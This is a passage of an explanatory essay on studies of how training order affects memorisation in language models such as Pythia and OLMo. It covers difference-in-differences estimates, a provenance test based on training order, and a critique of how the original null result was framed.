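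Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, returned to the same suite with a different measure. They defined memorisation as the difference between the log-likelihood that a model gives a sequence and the log-likelihood it would have given if it had never trained on it. Nobody can observe the second quantity in a single run, so they estimated it from text that the model never trained on:

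memorisation = (change for trained text) − (change for held-out text).

Both changes are measured from the checkpoint just before the model trains on the text to a chosen later one. If the average log-likelihood of some training sequences rises from −5,000 to −4,900 while that of held-out sequences rises from −5,010 to −4,918, the estimate is 100 − 92 = 8 nats. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the log-likelihood of the training sequences would have risen as much as that of the held-out ones if the model had not trained on them, which is reasonable when the data are in random order. It also assumes that text has no effect on the model before the model trains on it.

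They applied it to a sample of about 14,000 training sequences and 2,000 held-out ones. They used checkpoints every 1,000 steps up to step 95,000, within the models' first pass through the deduplicated Pile. Training on a text had a stronger immediate effect early in the run, but the models later forgot much of that early text. At the end of the first pass, memorisation was strongest for the most recent text. Larger models memorised more and kept it longer, while the 70M model showed no lasting memorisation.

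Lesci and colleagues note the conflict with *Pythia* and suspect that it comes from the different measures and statistics. This is plausible because log-likelihood reflects small gains, whereas exact reproduction reflects a gain only if it leads the model to reproduce the sequence exactly. Their analysis also accounts for when the model was trained on each text. They didn't isolate which of these differences mattered.

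Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found the effect while working on another problem. They wanted to prove that a suspect model derives from an open one, by testing whether it still carries traces of the open model's training order. They measured the rank correlation between each sequence's position in the open model's training and the log-likelihood the suspect model gives it. Because developers shuffle their data, an unrelated model should show no correlation beyond chance, so the test has an exact null distribution.

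The correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, which is 0.001 for a million sequences, the most they used. A correlation of 0.01 would then be ten standard errors from zero. They made the test more sensitive by subtracting the log-likelihood that an independently trained model gave each text, which removes variation from some texts being easier for any model. The test then needed about a tenth as many sequences. As a negative control, they tested the standard Pythia-6.9B against the order of the data used to train its deduplicated counterpart, and found a correlation near zero.

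Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested other suites. The effect appeared in three generations of OLMo models and in small models that they trained themselves on children's stories. In one OLMo model, traces of the order of the first pass were still detectable after training on another 544 billion tokens. Lesci and colleagues had changed the measure and kept the suite, and Kuditipudi and colleagues then changed both. Because the effect appeared on the original suite first, the earlier null result was most likely due to the measure.

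Biderman and colleagues present the episode as a model of good science, in which researchers stated a hypothesis before the experiment and responded to a null result by improving their methods. But a researcher who keeps refining her methods until an effect appears can never find her hypothesis wrong. The later studies are convincing because they had their own safeguards. Kuditipudi and colleagues showed that their test finds no effect in an unrelated model, and Lesci and colleagues used confidence intervals that account for the many combinations of text and checkpoint they examined.

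Calling the original finding "overturned" is also a little too simple. A correlation of 0.01 means that training order accounts for 0.01% of the variation in the ranks, which hardly justifies rearranging a dataset. The Pythia team had said that order has "little impact", without saying how large an effect would matter. If they had set a threshold, readers could tell whether the later results contradict their claim or only detect an effect too small to matter. The newer measures also concern likelihood rather than exact reproduction. However, Biderman and colleagues cite work on the LLM360 models in which memorisation scores rose sharply at the end of training and models progressively forgot earlier data.

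The evidence has changed more than the practical advice, which is still to put sensitive text early in training. *Pythia* suggested this to worried developers only so that they could notice unwanted memorisation before the run ended. Lesci and colleagues recommend it because the model will forget more of the text.

Publishing the models, checkpoints and data order made these corrections possible. It also helped Kuditipudi and colleagues find strong evidence (p = 10⁻⁶⁰) that the Pythia-2.8B model labelled as deduplicated was actually trained on the standard Pile. Li's earlier comparison of weights, an unrelated method, had also suggested this. Anyone repeating the memorisation analysis at that size should check the data order first, because using the wrong order would hide a real recency effect.

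The original mechanism is still untested. The Pythia team expected the model to memorize late text more because it has had little time to absorb it. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the effect, since large updates early in training overwrite what the model has just learned and small updates at the end preserve it. A researcher could test the two explanations by resuming training from one checkpoint twice, on the same text for the same number of steps, with a high learning rate in one copy and a low one in the other. Both copies should forget the earlier text equally if only the time since reading it matters, but the copy with the higher rate should forget more if the learning rate matters.
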